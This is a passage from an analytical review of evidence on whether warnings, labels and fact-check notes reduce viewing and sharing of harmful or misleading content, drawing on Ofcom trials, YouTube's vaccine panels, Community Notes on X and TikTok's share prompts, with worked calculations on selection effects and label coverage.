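| Auto-skip | 29.5 seconds | 15 seconds | about 15 seconds |
| Auto-play | 28.6 seconds | 24 seconds | about 25 seconds |

The last column is a rough estimate, because Ratajczak and colleagues don't say how many of the 341 zero-second cases came from each group. Notices didn't noticeably increase total viewing in either column, so selection alone could explain why the remaining viewers watched for longer. For active choice, selection would be enough if the people who pressed "skip" would otherwise have watched for an average of 5 to 14 seconds, depending on how one treats the videos that may not have played. That seems plausible for people who didn't want to see the video.

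The auto-skip group also fits this explanation. It accounts for the group's figures only if the people who skipped at the notice would otherwise have watched for about 17 to 23 seconds, which is close to the average for everyone. Most of them let the timer run out, so there is no reason to expect that they were unusually keen to avoid the video.

The notice could still have made some people curious enough to watch for longer, while others avoided the video and cancelled out the increase. But these calculations show that longer viewing among the remaining audience isn't evidence of a backfire in this trial. The active-choice notice also achieved very little by this measure, reducing viewing time by perhaps two or three seconds per video.

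The generic notice may not have reduced average viewing of the vaccine clip. Among people who started the clip, average viewing rose from 24 to 32 seconds with active choice. If 23 per cent skipped it at the notice, the average over everyone, including those who skipped, was still about 24 seconds. Ratajczak and colleagues don't give the share who skipped each clip at this notice, so that average could be somewhat higher or lower. Even if the average didn't change, some people saw none of the clip, and the total viewing came from a smaller audience that watched for longer.

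The result for the specific notice in 2022 is harder to interpret because the trial report doesn't give the share of people who skipped the vaccine clip at the notice. Selection could explain the whole rise in viewing from 48 to 73 seconds only if that share was at least 34 per cent. Ofcom's article on autoplay says that "up to 51%" of participants avoided harmful content after a warning. That figure seems to come from the 2022 trial, but the article doesn't identify the notice or the clip. If 51 per cent skipped at the misinformation notice, average viewing across all participants, including those who skipped, fell from 48 to about 36 seconds. If only 23 per cent skipped, as with the generic notice in 2023, it rose to about 56 seconds.

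Across all three clips, people who went past a specific notice watched for 5.3 seconds longer than those who went past a social-proof notice, a significant difference. The specific notice might have made them curious about the details of the misinformation. It might also have told people what they were about to see, so that those who continued were the ones who wanted to see it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how long each person would have watched without the notice, which they could estimate from the person's earlier viewing.

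### Likes, comments, shares and reports

Notices also reduced likes, mainly because fewer people watched. The table gives approximate numbers for every 100 harmful videos offered, including those that people skipped at the notice. Neither trial tested these differences for statistical significance.

| Group | Likes | Comments | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: no notice | 9 | 3 | 25 |
| 2022: generic | 5 | 2 | 20 |
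| 2022: social proof | 6 | 2 | 17 |
| 2022: specific | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| 2023: no notice | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| 2023: active choice | 7 | 4 | 21 |
| 2023: auto-skip | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| 2023: auto-play | 8 | 3 | 21 |

Participants shared too few harmful videos to show much about whether notices affect sharing. In 2022, participants without a notice shared an average of 0.04 harmful videos each, compared with 0.02 in each of the other groups. In groups of about 600 people, that is roughly 24 shares compared with 12. In 2023, people shared about 1 per cent of the harmful videos they watched, whether or not they had seen a notice. Other users couldn't see what participants shared, so participants didn't risk their reputations by sharing.

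The 2023 results look different if we count only the videos that people started. People liked 9 per cent of these in every group, but disliked 25 to 27 per cent after a notice, compared with 22 per cent without one. Ofcom suggests that the notices may have made people view the content more critically. Selection could also explain most of the rise in dislikes, if the people who skipped at the notice would otherwise have left within seconds, since people who leave that early rarely press any button. But selection should have raised the rate of likes too, unless the people who skipped would have liked the videos about as often as everyone else. The steady rate of likes therefore slightly suggests that the notices made some viewers less approving.

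Warnings may make viewers less likely to report harmful videos. In 2022, the social-proof and specific notices more than halved the odds that someone would report a video. In 2023, participants made 65 reports of harmful videos without a notice, 48 with active choice, 34 with auto-skip and 41 with auto-play, although these differences weren't statistically significant. The drop with active choice and auto-skip is about what one would expect given that fewer people watched. The drop in 2022 was larger, perhaps because people who read that a video contained misinformation, or that others had reported it, assumed the platform already knew. Lazard and colleagues' cancer labels, which asked people to report the post, increased reporting. A platform that relies on users' reports to find harmful videos could include a similar request in its notice.

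### Annoyance and neutral videos

Most participants didn't mind the notices. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant they strongly agreed the notices were annoying, the averages were between 2.4 and 2.6 in both trials. In 2022, people found the social-proof notice slightly more annoying than the generic one, and the specific notice slightly more useful. The countdowns in 2023 didn't significantly change either rating. These results show little sign of strong reactance, but participants saw only three notices in a short study, which is much less tiresome than seeing one every day.

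People who watched after a warning didn't generally regret it. In 2023, they rated "I regretted watching the video" about 2.8 out of 5 on average. About 40 per cent of participants thought the notice was a recommendation, and the type of default didn't affect this. This is a further reason to doubt that auto-skip worked because people took it as advice.

The notices didn't make people avoid the neutral videos. In 2023, participants skipped 60 per cent of these in the control group and 57 or 58 per cent in the other groups. In 2022, participants in every group watched the three neutral clips for an average of 76 to 79 seconds in total. This is somewhat reassuring for platforms that worry about losing viewers, although participants couldn't close the app without also leaving the study.

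### Limits of the two trials

Before they began, everyone in both trials saw a consent screen warning that some videos might show violence, extreme views or harmful content, and they could choose to leave. In total, 189 people left at this point in 2022 and 226 in 2023. The trials therefore measure what a notice adds to a general warning, among people who had already agreed to see such material. The earlier warning and the participants' agreement both probably made the effect smaller than it would be for someone who comes across an anti-vaccine video unexpectedly.

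Skipping was also very common whatever the content. People skipped most of the neutral videos in 2023, including a lesson on pull-ups. They earned points for finishing the study, and skipping let them finish sooner. A warning can do little to change the behaviour of people who would skip most videos anyway, and their choices are weak evidence of what they would do while relaxing at home.

The clips appeared in random order, regardless of the participant's interests. A recommender chooses videos that the viewer is likely to want, so someone who is recommended an anti-vaccine video may be much more inclined to play it than the average participant. Neither trial report compares people with different views on vaccines. The 2023 report does compare age groups. People aged 18 to 24 skipped 64 per cent of the harmful videos, compared with 72 per cent for those aged 55 to 69. But these figures combine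 all four trial groups, so they can't show whether young people responded differently to the warnings.

Neither trial measured belief, so they don't show whether the word "misinformation" made the claims less convincing to those who watched. They also couldn't test the implied-truth effect, because every harmful video carried a notice in the groups that saw notices, and the videos without one were about subjects such as optical illusions and pancakes. To test it, researchers would have to leave the notice off some of the vaccine videos and see whether people watched or believed those more.

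The trials also put notices on half of the videos, so they can't show how people would react to rare warnings or whether people would start to ignore frequent ones. Ofcom acknowledges this and suggests working with a real platform to study repeated exposure.

### Warnings on anti-vaccine posts and state media

*Forewarned is Forearmed?* (Petrov, 2025) compared four kinds of warning for anti-vaccine content on VKontakte, one of the largest social networks in Russia, although it used posts and not recommended videos. The warnings were a pop-up that blocked the post, a permanent banner, a message that refuted the claim, and a combined design based on what users said they wanted. VKontakte had begun showing its own pop-up warning on anti-vaccine communities in 2019. By 2025, it no longer appeared even in communities with more than 50,000 members, and the company hadn't explained why.

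The refutation stated a fact, mentioned the myth, explained the error in it and repeated the fact. Users preferred this format in a test with 169 people. But in an online experiment with 309 people, none of the four formats significantly reduced willingness to like, share or comment on an anti-vaccine post.

This result is some evidence against large effects on engagement with vaccine content, but the experiment was small for a comparison of four formats. It could easily have missed a fall of about a quarter in willingness to share, the average that Martel and Rand found for headlines. It also measured what people said they would do with a post, not whether they would open it. A pop-up that persuades people not to open a post could be useful even if it has no effect on those who do.

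Petrov also raises a problem with the wording of the Kantar notice. Anti-vaccine posts often mention side effects that are real but rare, so it would be wrong to call them false. A better warning might state that the benefits of vaccination far outweigh the risk. Likewise, "This video contains misinformation" would be hard to defend for a video that misleads people by selecting true stories.

Petrov cites work by Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross on how the position of a label beside a video affects whether people notice it. In 2020, they tested YouTube's labels for state-controlled media on an election video from the Russian channel RT. The labels reduced the video's influence only when they were prominent. A notice that fills the screen avoids this problem. However, the YouTube labels told viewers who controls RT, which is different from judging whether a claim is true.

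### Choosing once instead of before every video

A platform could ask people when they sign up whether they want to avoid harmful content, and recommend less of it to those who do. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,500 UK adults in November and December 2023. Participants joined a mock social network, chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content", and then saw a feed of 24 videos and text posts. The feed included 12 items with hate, violence or misinformation for people who chose all content, and two for people who chose the reduced setting.

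When neither option was preselected, 24 per cent chose reduced content. That share fell to 15 per cent when the platform preselected all content, and rose to 29 per cent when examples of sensitive content appeared on the same screen. In the control group, the examples were behind a "Learn more" link that only five people clicked. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that a vague phrase like "sensitive content" leaves some people unaware of what they are agreeing to see. The generic notice in the Ofcom trials had the same weakness.

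Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) describes a small additional experiment in which the platform selected the reduced setting in advance, and 42 per cent of people kept it. Because this experiment came after the main trial, the comparison with the original 24 per cent isn't fully randomised. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the protective default would lower the average number of sensitive items in a feed from about 9.6 to 7.8, a fall of less than a fifth.

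Most people overrode that default, although they tend to keep other protective settings. In Ofcom's 2026 trial of 8,918 participants, 92 per cent of the adults who looked at their settings for location sharing, friend suggestions and direct messages left all of them at the safest level. The mock platform had no messaging, so participants lost nothing by keeping those settings. A reduced feed withholds something people may want to see, and defaults seem to have less effect in that case. An auto-skip notice would probably also have less effect on viewers who are keen on anti-vaccine videos.

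Shakhina and colleagues let participants change their setting after seeing the feed, and 87 per cent of the control group kept theirs. People who had started with the default were no more likely to switch than anyone else. This could mean that they were content with their setting, or that they didn't care enough to change it. Of those who switched to reduced content, 43 per cent said they had seen something upsetting, while 65 per cent of those who switched the other way said they were curious to see what would change.

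A setting of this kind interrupts people only once, and it can keep harmful videos out of their recommendations. But people have to choose before they know what the platform will recommend, and someone who accepts "all content" at sign-up might still want to skip a particular vaccine video a year later. A warning before the video lets them decide when it comes up, so a platform has reason to offer both.

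## Do labels reduce engagement on live platforms?

People in the Ofcom trials knew they were taking part in a study. On a live platform, people watch and share for their own reasons, so a label's effect there is more informative. It is also harder to isolate, because companies seldom add labels at random. They tend to label posts that are already spreading, and they often stop recommending those posts at about the same time.

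The best evidence comes from X, where fact-checking notes written by users nearly halve the reposts and likes a post gets after the note appears. The notes reduce views much less, and most of a post's spread usually happens before the note appears. YouTube's labels on vaccine videos are more like a warning before a recommended video, but the evidence about them is weaker.

### YouTube's vaccine panels

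In February 2019, YouTube expanded the information panels it attached to anti-vaccine videos. According to Tubefilter (2019), the panels had previously appeared only on videos that mentioned the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The new panels linked to Wikipedia's page on vaccine hesitancy, which, according to Engadget (2019), described hesitancy as one of the top ten threats to global health. The panels therefore gave viewers information about the subject but didn't label the video false.

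*The Effects of an Informational Intervention on Attention to Anti-Vaccination Content* (Kim, Yalcin and colleagues, 2020) found that views of the affected videos fell, both overall and compared with a matched set of videos that had no panel. This comparison helps rule out causes that affect all videos alike. For example, if people had simply lost interest in vaccines that spring, views of both groups should have fallen by similar amounts.

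Matching can't remove the effect of any other change YouTube made only to the videos with panels, and YouTube made at least two other changes at the time. The BBC's *YouTube takes ads off 'anti-vax' video channels* reports that YouTube stopped showing adverts on many anti-vaccine channels and was stopping anti-vaccine videos from appearing in recommendations. A literature review in *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) describes Kim and colleagues' sample as videos that had either lost their adverts or gained the Wikipedia link, and attributes the fall in traffic to both measures.

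Losing adverts wouldn't deter viewers, though it could give uploaders less reason to promote their videos. The change to recommendations is a more serious problem for the study. YouTube had announced in January 2019 that it would recommend harmful misinformation, such as fake miracle cures, less often. It said the change would be gradual and would at first affect only a very small set of videos in the United States.

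*YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) describes two audits which suggest that recommendations of some kinds of video then fell sharply. In one, the share of recommendations going to a group of politically extreme channels fell from 7.8 per cent in the first two weeks of February 2019 to 0.4 per cent in the two weeks after 15 February. In the other, recommendations of conspiracy videos fell markedly in April and reached their lowest point in May. Neither audit was specifically about vaccine videos, but both falls came soon before or after the new panels appeared.

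YouTube's own figures also suggest a large effect. In *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, the company says it made more than 30 changes to reduce recommendations of harmful misinformation and "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. By autumn 2019, the time Americans spent watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70 per cent.

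A fall of that size could easily hide the effect of a panel. Suppose such recommendations accounted for 40 per cent of an anti-vaccine video's views and YouTube cut them by 70 per cent. The video would lose 28 per cent of its views even if every viewer ignored the panel.

The panel's position is another reason to suspect the recommender. YouTube showed the panels to people watching the video, so most had already opened it when they saw one. A panel could still reduce later views, for instance if people shared the video less or left early, which might lead the system to recommend it less. But it couldn't make someone skip the video before it started, as an interstitial can. It also couldn't attract people who hadn't yet seen the video, so the study provides very little evidence about the forbidden-fruit effect.

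Looking only at views from other websites wouldn't fully solve the problem, because links to videos may also become less common there when YouTube stops recommending them. Buntain and colleagues examined how often people shared YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the January announcement. They compared sharing after the announcement with a projection of the earlier trend. Sharing of videos from the extreme political channels and of videos identified as conspiracy content declined on both sites, although other causes are possible. Sharing of videos from channels that specialise in conspiracy theories rose on Reddit.

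YouTube could find out whether the panel reduces views by showing it to a random half of viewers while recommending the video to everyone in the same way. Outsiders could make a better comparison if they knew which videos YouTube had demoted and when, because they could then compare demoted videos with and without a panel. Without that experiment or those data, Kim and colleagues' result shows that YouTube's measures together probably reduced views, but not that the panels did.

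### Labels on tweets about the 2020 election

Twitter labelled many tweets about the 2020 US election, and those tweets spread more than others. In *I Won the Election!*, Zannettou (2021) collected 79 million tweets that about 168,000 verified users, mostly public figures and organisations, posted or reposted during 2020. The data included 2,244 tweets with a warning label below them. On 58 per cent of these, the label was "This claim about election fraud is disputed".

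Zannettou compared each user's labelled tweets with their unlabelled ones, using the 115 users who had at least three labelled tweets. He averaged engagement for each user, then took the median across users.

| Average engagement per tweet for the median user | Without a label | With a label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 3,834 | 10,304 | 2.7 |
| Retweets | 1,129 | 3,533 | 3.1 |
| Quotes (retweets with a comment) | 123 | 351 | 2.9 |
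| Replies | 236 | 494 | 2.1 |

These figures are not clear evidence of a forbidden-fruit effect. Zannettou thinks Twitter probably labeled the tweets because they were already popular, since the company prioritized tweets with high engagement. His analysis also counts all of a tweet's engagement, including any from before the label was added.

The ratios can't reveal the label's effect even if every label appeared immediately. If labelled tweets would have been s times as popular as a user's other tweets without a label, and the label removes a fraction e of their retweets, then

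observed ratio = s × (1 − e).

The observed retweet ratio of 3.1 could mean that the label had no effect on tweets that would have been 3.1 times as popular anyway, or that it removed a quarter of the retweets from tweets that would otherwise have been about 4.2 times as popular. Comparing tweets from the same person doesn't help much, because a president's claim that he has won an election attracts more attention than his routine announcements. Donald Trump alone posted 14 per cent of the labelled tweets.

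The larger number of quotes doesn't necessarily mean more support, either. Zannettou read 150 randomly chosen tweets that quoted a labelled one. In 37, people mocked or expressed feelings about the author or the claim. They debunked the claim in 19 and reinforced it in only six. Democrats wrote more than half of the quotes in his data, while Republicans had posted nearly three-quarters of the labelled tweets. Counting every quote as engagement would make this criticism look like evidence that the label had failed.

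### Community Notes on X

Community Notes, X's system for user-written fact-checks, gives researchers a better way to estimate a label's effect. Any participant can propose a note on a misleading post, but X shows it only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. X publishes when each note appeared, so researchers can separate engagement before the note from engagement after it.

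Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes between March and June 2023, recording their views, likes, replies and reposts every five minutes. X attached notes to 6,757 of these posts. For each one, the researchers estimated what would have happened without the note by combining posts whose proposed notes never appeared. This combination is called a synthetic control, and its engagement at time t is

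Ŷ(t) = w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … + wₙYₙ(t),

where Y₁ to Yₙ are the engagement counts of the other posts and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. The researchers chose the weights so that the combination followed the real post as closely as possible on every measure before the note appeared, using up to 12 hours of history. Any gap that opened up afterwards is their estimate of the note's effect, after a statistical correction for imperfect matches.

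For example, suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears and gains another 200 in the next two days. Its synthetic control also starts at 1,000 but gains 400. The note has prevented 200 reposts, which is 50 per cent of the 400 the post would have gained after the note appeared, but only 14 per cent of the 1,400 it would have had in total.

The first two columns of figures in this table are Slaughter and colleagues' averages, measured 48 hours after the note. The last column is calculated from them. If a share b of the engagement comes before the note, and the note reduces the rest by a fraction r, total engagement falls by (1 − b) × r. For reposts, b is therefore 1 − 11.6/46.1, or about 75 per cent.

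| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change in the post's total | Share of the total that came before the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% | 75% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% | 70% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% | 68% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% | 59% |

The fall in views is small in percentage terms but amounts to about 160,000 views per post, because the average post in the study would have had 2.9 million without a note. Fewer views can't explain most of the fall in likes and reposts, because likes per view also fell by about 35 per cent and reposts per view by about 38 per cent after a note appeared. Replies per view fell by only 10 per cent, so people who saw the note were less willing to endorse the post but almost as willing to discuss it.

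An experiment by X gave broadly similar results. Slaughter and colleagues report that the company compared users who could see notes with users who couldn't, and that notes reduced likes and reposts of misleading posts by 25 to 34 per cent. This test measures individual decisions well, but it can miss some of the effect on a post's total spread. If someone who sees a note doesn't repost the post, their followers may never see it, including followers in the group without notes.

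The effect on views is the least useful guide to what a warning before a video could do. On X, people see the note together with the post, so the note can't prevent that view. It can reduce views only indirectly, when fewer people share the post or when X's recommender shows it to fewer people because it gets fewer likes and reposts. An interstitial appears before the video, so it could have a larger effect on viewing than a note does, even if its effect on sharing were no larger.

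### Whether the notes caused the fall

Posts that receive notes may differ from those that don't. For example, a note might not appear because the post was less clearly false. Slaughter and colleagues repeated their analysis using only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly, and again after taking the posts' meaning into account. Neither change altered their conclusions. They also pretended each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did and, as expected, found no effect during that hour.

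These checks make it unlikely that engagement with the posts was already slowing. They can't fully rule out that something else reduced engagement at the same time as the note, such as a news report debunking the same claim just as raters agreed on the note. But such coincidences would have to be common to explain a fall of nearly half across more than 6,000 posts.

Chuai and colleagues used a different method and estimated that notes reduced later reposts by 46 to 55 per cent in each month from March to June 2023. Slaughter and colleagues estimated a 46 per cent reduction for the whole period. The similar results are reassuring, but both studies were observational and covered the same platform at the same time.

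The effect of launching the programme is less clear. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) examined two expansions, first across the United States and then worldwide. In one analysis, the US expansion was associated with fewer retweets and likes on misleading tweets, but the worldwide expansion brought no significant further reduction. These results are compatible with notes reducing engagement on individual tweets. If three-quarters of a tweet's reposts happen before a note appears and the note halves the rest, total reposts fall by only about 12 per cent, which is much harder to detect when comparing different tweets from different periods.

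### How much depends on speed

The effect of a note on a post's total reposts depends heavily on how quickly the note appears. Slaughter and colleagues divided the posts into four equal groups by the time between each post and its note. The last column uses the same calculation as before.

| Time until the note appeared | Change in later reposts | Change in total reposts | Share of reposts that came before the note |
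|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% | 72% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% | 89% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% | 98% |

Even in the fastest group, half of the reposts came before the note. The groups contain different posts, so speed may not fully explain the differences between them, but the last column shows that a note attached after two days comes too late to prevent most reposts, because almost all of them have already happened.

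Late notes may attract attention to a post. In the group that received notes most slowly, posts gained 13.6 per cent more views and 27 per cent more replies after the note than their synthetic controls did. Posts with few reposts before the note also often gained a small number of reposts afterwards. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that a note can make people notice a post they would otherwise have missed.

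This increase is the closest result to a forbidden-fruit effect in the data from X, but the extra attention doesn't seem to have been approval. Likes in the slowest group fell by 22.2 per cent after the note, and the change in reposts was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the extra viewers may have come to read the correction or argue with the author. The increase also applies to the little activity left after two days, so it probably adds few views compared with the number an early note prevents.

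Since 2023, X has started processing ratings and displaying notes faster, and it now automatically attaches an existing note to other posts with the same image or link. Slaughter and colleagues expect these changes to increase the total reduction in engagement. Their estimates predate the changes, so they may understate what a faster system could achieve.

### Which posts and audiences respond most

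Notes worked about as well on videos as on other media. Later reposts fell by 45.6 per cent for posts with a single video, compared with 50.7 per cent for posts with a single image and 37.9 per cent for text alone. This is evidence that labels' effects aren't limited to headlines, but the figures cover only reposts, not whether people watched the videos or for how long.

The largest effects were on posts that note writers had criticised for altered media or misleading satire. A note on such a post can give readers a simple, decisive fact, such as that a photograph is fake. Notes readable by a child of about ten or eleven were associated with a 47.4 per cent fall in later reposts, compared with 38.8 per cent for notes that required more than ten years of schooling. Notes of two or three sentences did slightly better than shorter or longer ones.

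Later reposts fell by 55.1 per cent on right-leaning posts with notes and 41.8 per cent on left-leaning ones. If conservatives resented fact-checks enough to defy them, the drop should have been smaller on right-leaning posts. But the two figures come from different posts, which may differ in other ways. X also shows a note only if people with different views find it helpful, so a label that a platform or health authority imposed without such agreement might provoke more resistance.

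Notes also shortened the chains in which one person reposts from another, by more than the fall in reposts alone would explain. This suggests that notes had less effect on people who received the post directly from its author than on people further away. Slaughter and colleagues point out that followers may share the author's beliefs or feel some loyalty. On a video platform, a channel's subscribers could likewise be harder to influence than people who find the video through a recommendation. If so, a warning might reduce engagement more on recommended videos than on videos people seek out, though nobody tested this on X.

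Slaughter and colleagues couldn't measure the implied-truth effect. Only 17 per cent of the posts with proposed notes received one, and the researchers couldn't count misleading posts that had no proposed note. Their results therefore show how notes affect the posts that carry them, not how the whole programme affects how much misinformation people see.

### Prompts that interrupt sharing

In early 2021, TikTok product manager Gina Hernandez announced that the platform would put a warning banner on videos with unverified claims. Anyone who tried to share one would see a prompt and have to choose between cancelling and sharing anyway. TikTok reported that, in a test, people shared flagged videos at a 24 per cent lower rate and liked them 7 per cent less.

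People see the prompt only after pressing the share button, so it probably had little effect on likes. The 7 per cent fall in likes is therefore a better guide to the effect of the banner alone than the fall in shares. It is far smaller than the effect of Community Notes on likes, even when measured per view. The most likely reason is that a note includes an explanation of what is wrong with the post, while the banner only labelled the claim as unverified.

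The fall in sharing could come partly from the interruption itself. In October 2020, Twitter began asking users to add a comment before retweeting. It dropped this change in December, and Lifewire reports that the company recorded a 20 per cent decrease in sharing. The prompt appeared on ordinary tweets and included no warning about their accuracy. If an extra step alone can reduce sharing by about a fifth, much of TikTok's 24 per cent fall may have come from the extra step rather than the warning. The tests ran on different platforms, so the difference of four percentage points isn't an estimate of what the warning added.

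Interstitial warnings also add a step, because viewers must tap before the video plays. If a neutral screen that required the same tap reduced viewing nearly as much, the warning's effect would come mostly from that small obstacle, which would reduce viewing of accurate videos about vaccines too.

TikTok's result also applies to a limited set of videos. Gizmodo reports that TikTok removed videos that its fact-checking partners clearly debunked, and used the label only when their findings were inconclusive. The test therefore can't show how people respond to being told firmly that a video is misinformation, which might have a larger effect.

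Like YouTube with its panels, TikTok combined its label with a change to recommendations. Engadget reports that flagged videos would not appear in other users' For You feeds, the main place where TikTok recommends videos. If people in the test reached flagged videos mostly through accounts they followed or links from friends, they may have been more committed than typical viewers of the feed. Lower exposure affects shares per view less than total shares, but shares per view still depend on who the remaining viewers are.

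### What companies leave unpublished

Lifewire points out that Hernandez's announcement gave neither the length of the test nor the number of participants. Without these, readers cannot tell how precise the 24 per cent figure is or whether the effect faded as people got used to the prompt. Irrational Labs, the behavioural science firm that helped design the feature, gives the same figure in *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok*, but it has an interest in the result, so its report isn't an independent check.

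TikTok published a result, but platforms rarely mention testing when they announce a measure. Yadav (2021), in *Platform Interventions*, catalogued 92 measures that 14 platforms had announced against organised attempts to mislead the public. Most were labels or links to reliable information. Only 8 per cent of the announcements mentioned whether or how the company had tested the measure before introducing it. Yadav thinks companies probably do test such changes and so have more data than they share. She looked only at the first announcements, and platforms sometimes release results later.

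Companies may be more likely to publish favourable results, which would make labels look more effective than they are. A company that finds a 24 per cent fall in sharing has a good reason to announce it, while one that finds no effect, or an increase in clicks, can change the design without publishing the result.

Companies also publish figures that count only how often labels appear. YouTube said in 2019 that its information panels had appeared more than 3.5 billion times since June 2018. That total includes notices about state-funded broadcasters as well as panels on vaccine videos, and it doesn't show whether anyone read a panel or stopped watching, or how many videos should have had one. *Broken Promises*, by the campaign group Tech Transparency Project, reported that false videos about Covid-19 vaccines often lacked the panel YouTube had promised.

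The most useful figures for judging a warning before a recommended video would be how many people were offered the video, how many started it and how long they watched in total, with and without the warning. For a fair comparison, the platform would have to assign the warning at random and keep the recommendations the same for both groups. It would also have to follow viewers long enough to see whether those who skipped the video went on to watch another with the same claim.

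## Does labelling only some recommended videos cost more than it gains?

Labelling only some harmful videos probably does more good than harm if viewers realise how few videos the platform checks. If they think it checks most of them, they may take a missing warning as a sign that a video is accurate, and this can outweigh the benefit of the labels. The video trials didn't test this, so the best estimates come from experiments with headlines and from a model of how people reason.

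### The break-even point in the 2019 experiment

In Pennycook and colleagues' 2019 experiment, "FALSE" labels lowered willingness to share the false headlines that carried them by 13.7 percentage points and raised it by 6.4 points for the other false headlines. Suppose a platform labels a share q of false items and both effects stay the same whatever q is. The average change in sharing across all false items is then

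−13.7q + 6.4(1 − q) = 6.4 − 20.1q.

The average change in willingness to share false headlines is zero when q, the share of them with labels, is 6.4/20.1, or about 32 per cent. Below that coverage, labels would do net harm. At 10 per cent coverage, for example, average willingness would rise by 4.4 points. In the experiment, three-quarters of the false headlines had labels, and average willingness to share false headlines fell by 8.7 points.

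But the two effects probably change with coverage. The 6.4-point rise came from participants who had read that fact-checkers had checked 75 per cent of the headlines. In the same paper's Bayesian model, a reader who thinks 30 per cent of items are true finds an unlabelled item 29 points more credible if they believe 75 per cent of items are checked, but only 2 points more if they believe 10 per cent are.

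If the effect on sharing shrank in the same proportion, the 6.4-point rise would become about 0.4 points. Labelling 10 per cent of false headlines would then lower average sharing by about one point. This estimate is rough, because sharing doesn't depend only on what people believe, and the warning effect could change when labels are rare.

In the 2017 experiment, tags lowered belief in tagged false headlines by 3.3 points and raised belief in untagged ones by 0.9 points. If those effects stayed the same at any level of coverage, the break-even point would be 21 per cent coverage rather than 32. Neither figure is a safe target for a platform, because each depends on how one experiment presented its labels.

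For a warning before a video, viewing time matters as well as sharing. The active-choice notice in Ofcom's 2023 trial reduced average viewing of a harmful clip by perhaps two or three seconds. If a platform put that notice on 10 per cent of harmful videos, people would cancel the whole benefit by watching each unlabelled one for 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer. For auto-skip, which reduced viewing by about 9 to 11 seconds, the increase would have to be a little over a second. When a warning has only a small effect on the videos that carry it, a very small increase in viewing of the rest can therefore cancel its benefit.

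### Why perceived coverage matters more than actual coverage

In the model, when a reader correctly judges what share of items is checked, labels lower their belief in false items and raise their belief in true ones, but leave their average belief across all items unchanged. If fact-checkers check 10 per cent of items and make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, and the reader knows this, average belief in false items falls by 0.8 points and average belief in true items rises by 1.9.

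To see what happens when the reader is wrong, let a be the share of items that fact-checkers really check and c the share that the reader thinks they check. A false item gets a label with probability a(1 − e), where e is the error rate. Average belief in false items is therefore

a(1 − e) × P(true | label) + [1 − a(1 − e)] × P(true | no label).

The first probability doesn't depend on c, but the second rises with it. The table shows the change in average belief in false items, in percentage points, for a reader who thinks 30 per cent of items are true.

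| Share the reader thinks fact-checkers check | 10% really checked | 50% really checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | −12.1 |
| 30% | +3.8 | −9.5 |
| 50% | +10.3 | −5.7 |
| 75% | +23.5 | +2.0 |

With 10 per cent of items really checked, labels start to do harm once the reader thinks the figure is above 14 per cent. With 50 per cent checked, the threshold is 70 per cent. In both cases the reader has to overestimate coverage by a factor of about 1.4, and the same factor applies at every level of coverage. If p is the share of items that the reader thinks are true, harm begins when

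c / a > (1 − e) / [pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)].

Labels do more harm than good if the reader expects a larger share of all items to be labelled than the share of false items that actually are labelled.

The factor is larger for more trusting viewers. It is about 6.8 for someone who thinks nine in ten videos are accurate, because that person already believes most false videos and a missing warning can't add much to that belief. A missing warning can add more for someone who is suspicious of most videos, so a smaller misjudgment is enough to cause harm.

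Readers who overestimate how many items fact-checkers check may not correct the mistake just by seeing few labels. Suppose a reader thinks that fact-checkers check 75 per cent of items and that 70 per cent of items are false. They would expect labels on about half of all items. If fact-checkers really check 10 per cent, the reader would see labels on about 7 per cent and should notice the difference. They could conclude that fact-checkers check few items, but they could also conclude that fact-checkers check nearly everything and that nearly everything is true.

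We don't know how much people overestimate coverage on real platforms. In Pennycook and colleagues' 2017 experiment, only about half of the participants asked about untagged headlines correctly answered that nobody had checked them yet. Another 21.5 per cent thought fact-checkers had verified them, and 28.3 per cent chose some other answer. This shows that the misunderstanding is common, at least among people who have just started seeing labels, but it doesn't give a value for c to compare with a platform's real coverage.

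### How much harmful content carries a label

The most detailed figures come from Community Notes on X. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which adopted a similar system in 2025, publishes 6 per cent. These percentages don't measure how many posts get a note, because some posts attract several notes and some notes should not be published. Laprevotte also cites De and colleagues, who found that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never showed one.

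Even that figure leaves out harmful posts for which nobody proposed a note. A post also counts as covered even if its note appeared after most people had seen it. In Slaughter and colleagues' data from 2023, X attached notes to 17 per cent of posts with proposed notes, and about 59 per cent of the views of those 17 per cent came before the note. If posts with and without notes were equally popular, only about 7 per cent of views of posts with proposed notes would have included a note. The share of views is a more useful measure of coverage for a warning meant to stop people watching.

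X's coverage is low partly because notes don't get enough ratings. Its scoring system pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero. In simplified form, a note with k ratings gets

score = r × k / (k + 9),

where r measures how helpful raters found the note, after adjusting for how generous they usually are and for their political leanings. X requires a score of at least 0.40. With 9 ratings, a note needs an r of 0.80 to qualify, but with 36 ratings it needs only 0.50. This protects the system from small groups of friendly raters, but it also delays good notes.

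Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed X's other main tests but not this one. About a third would have qualified if they had kept getting ratings of the same quality. Among the older notes in that third, 44 per cent received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

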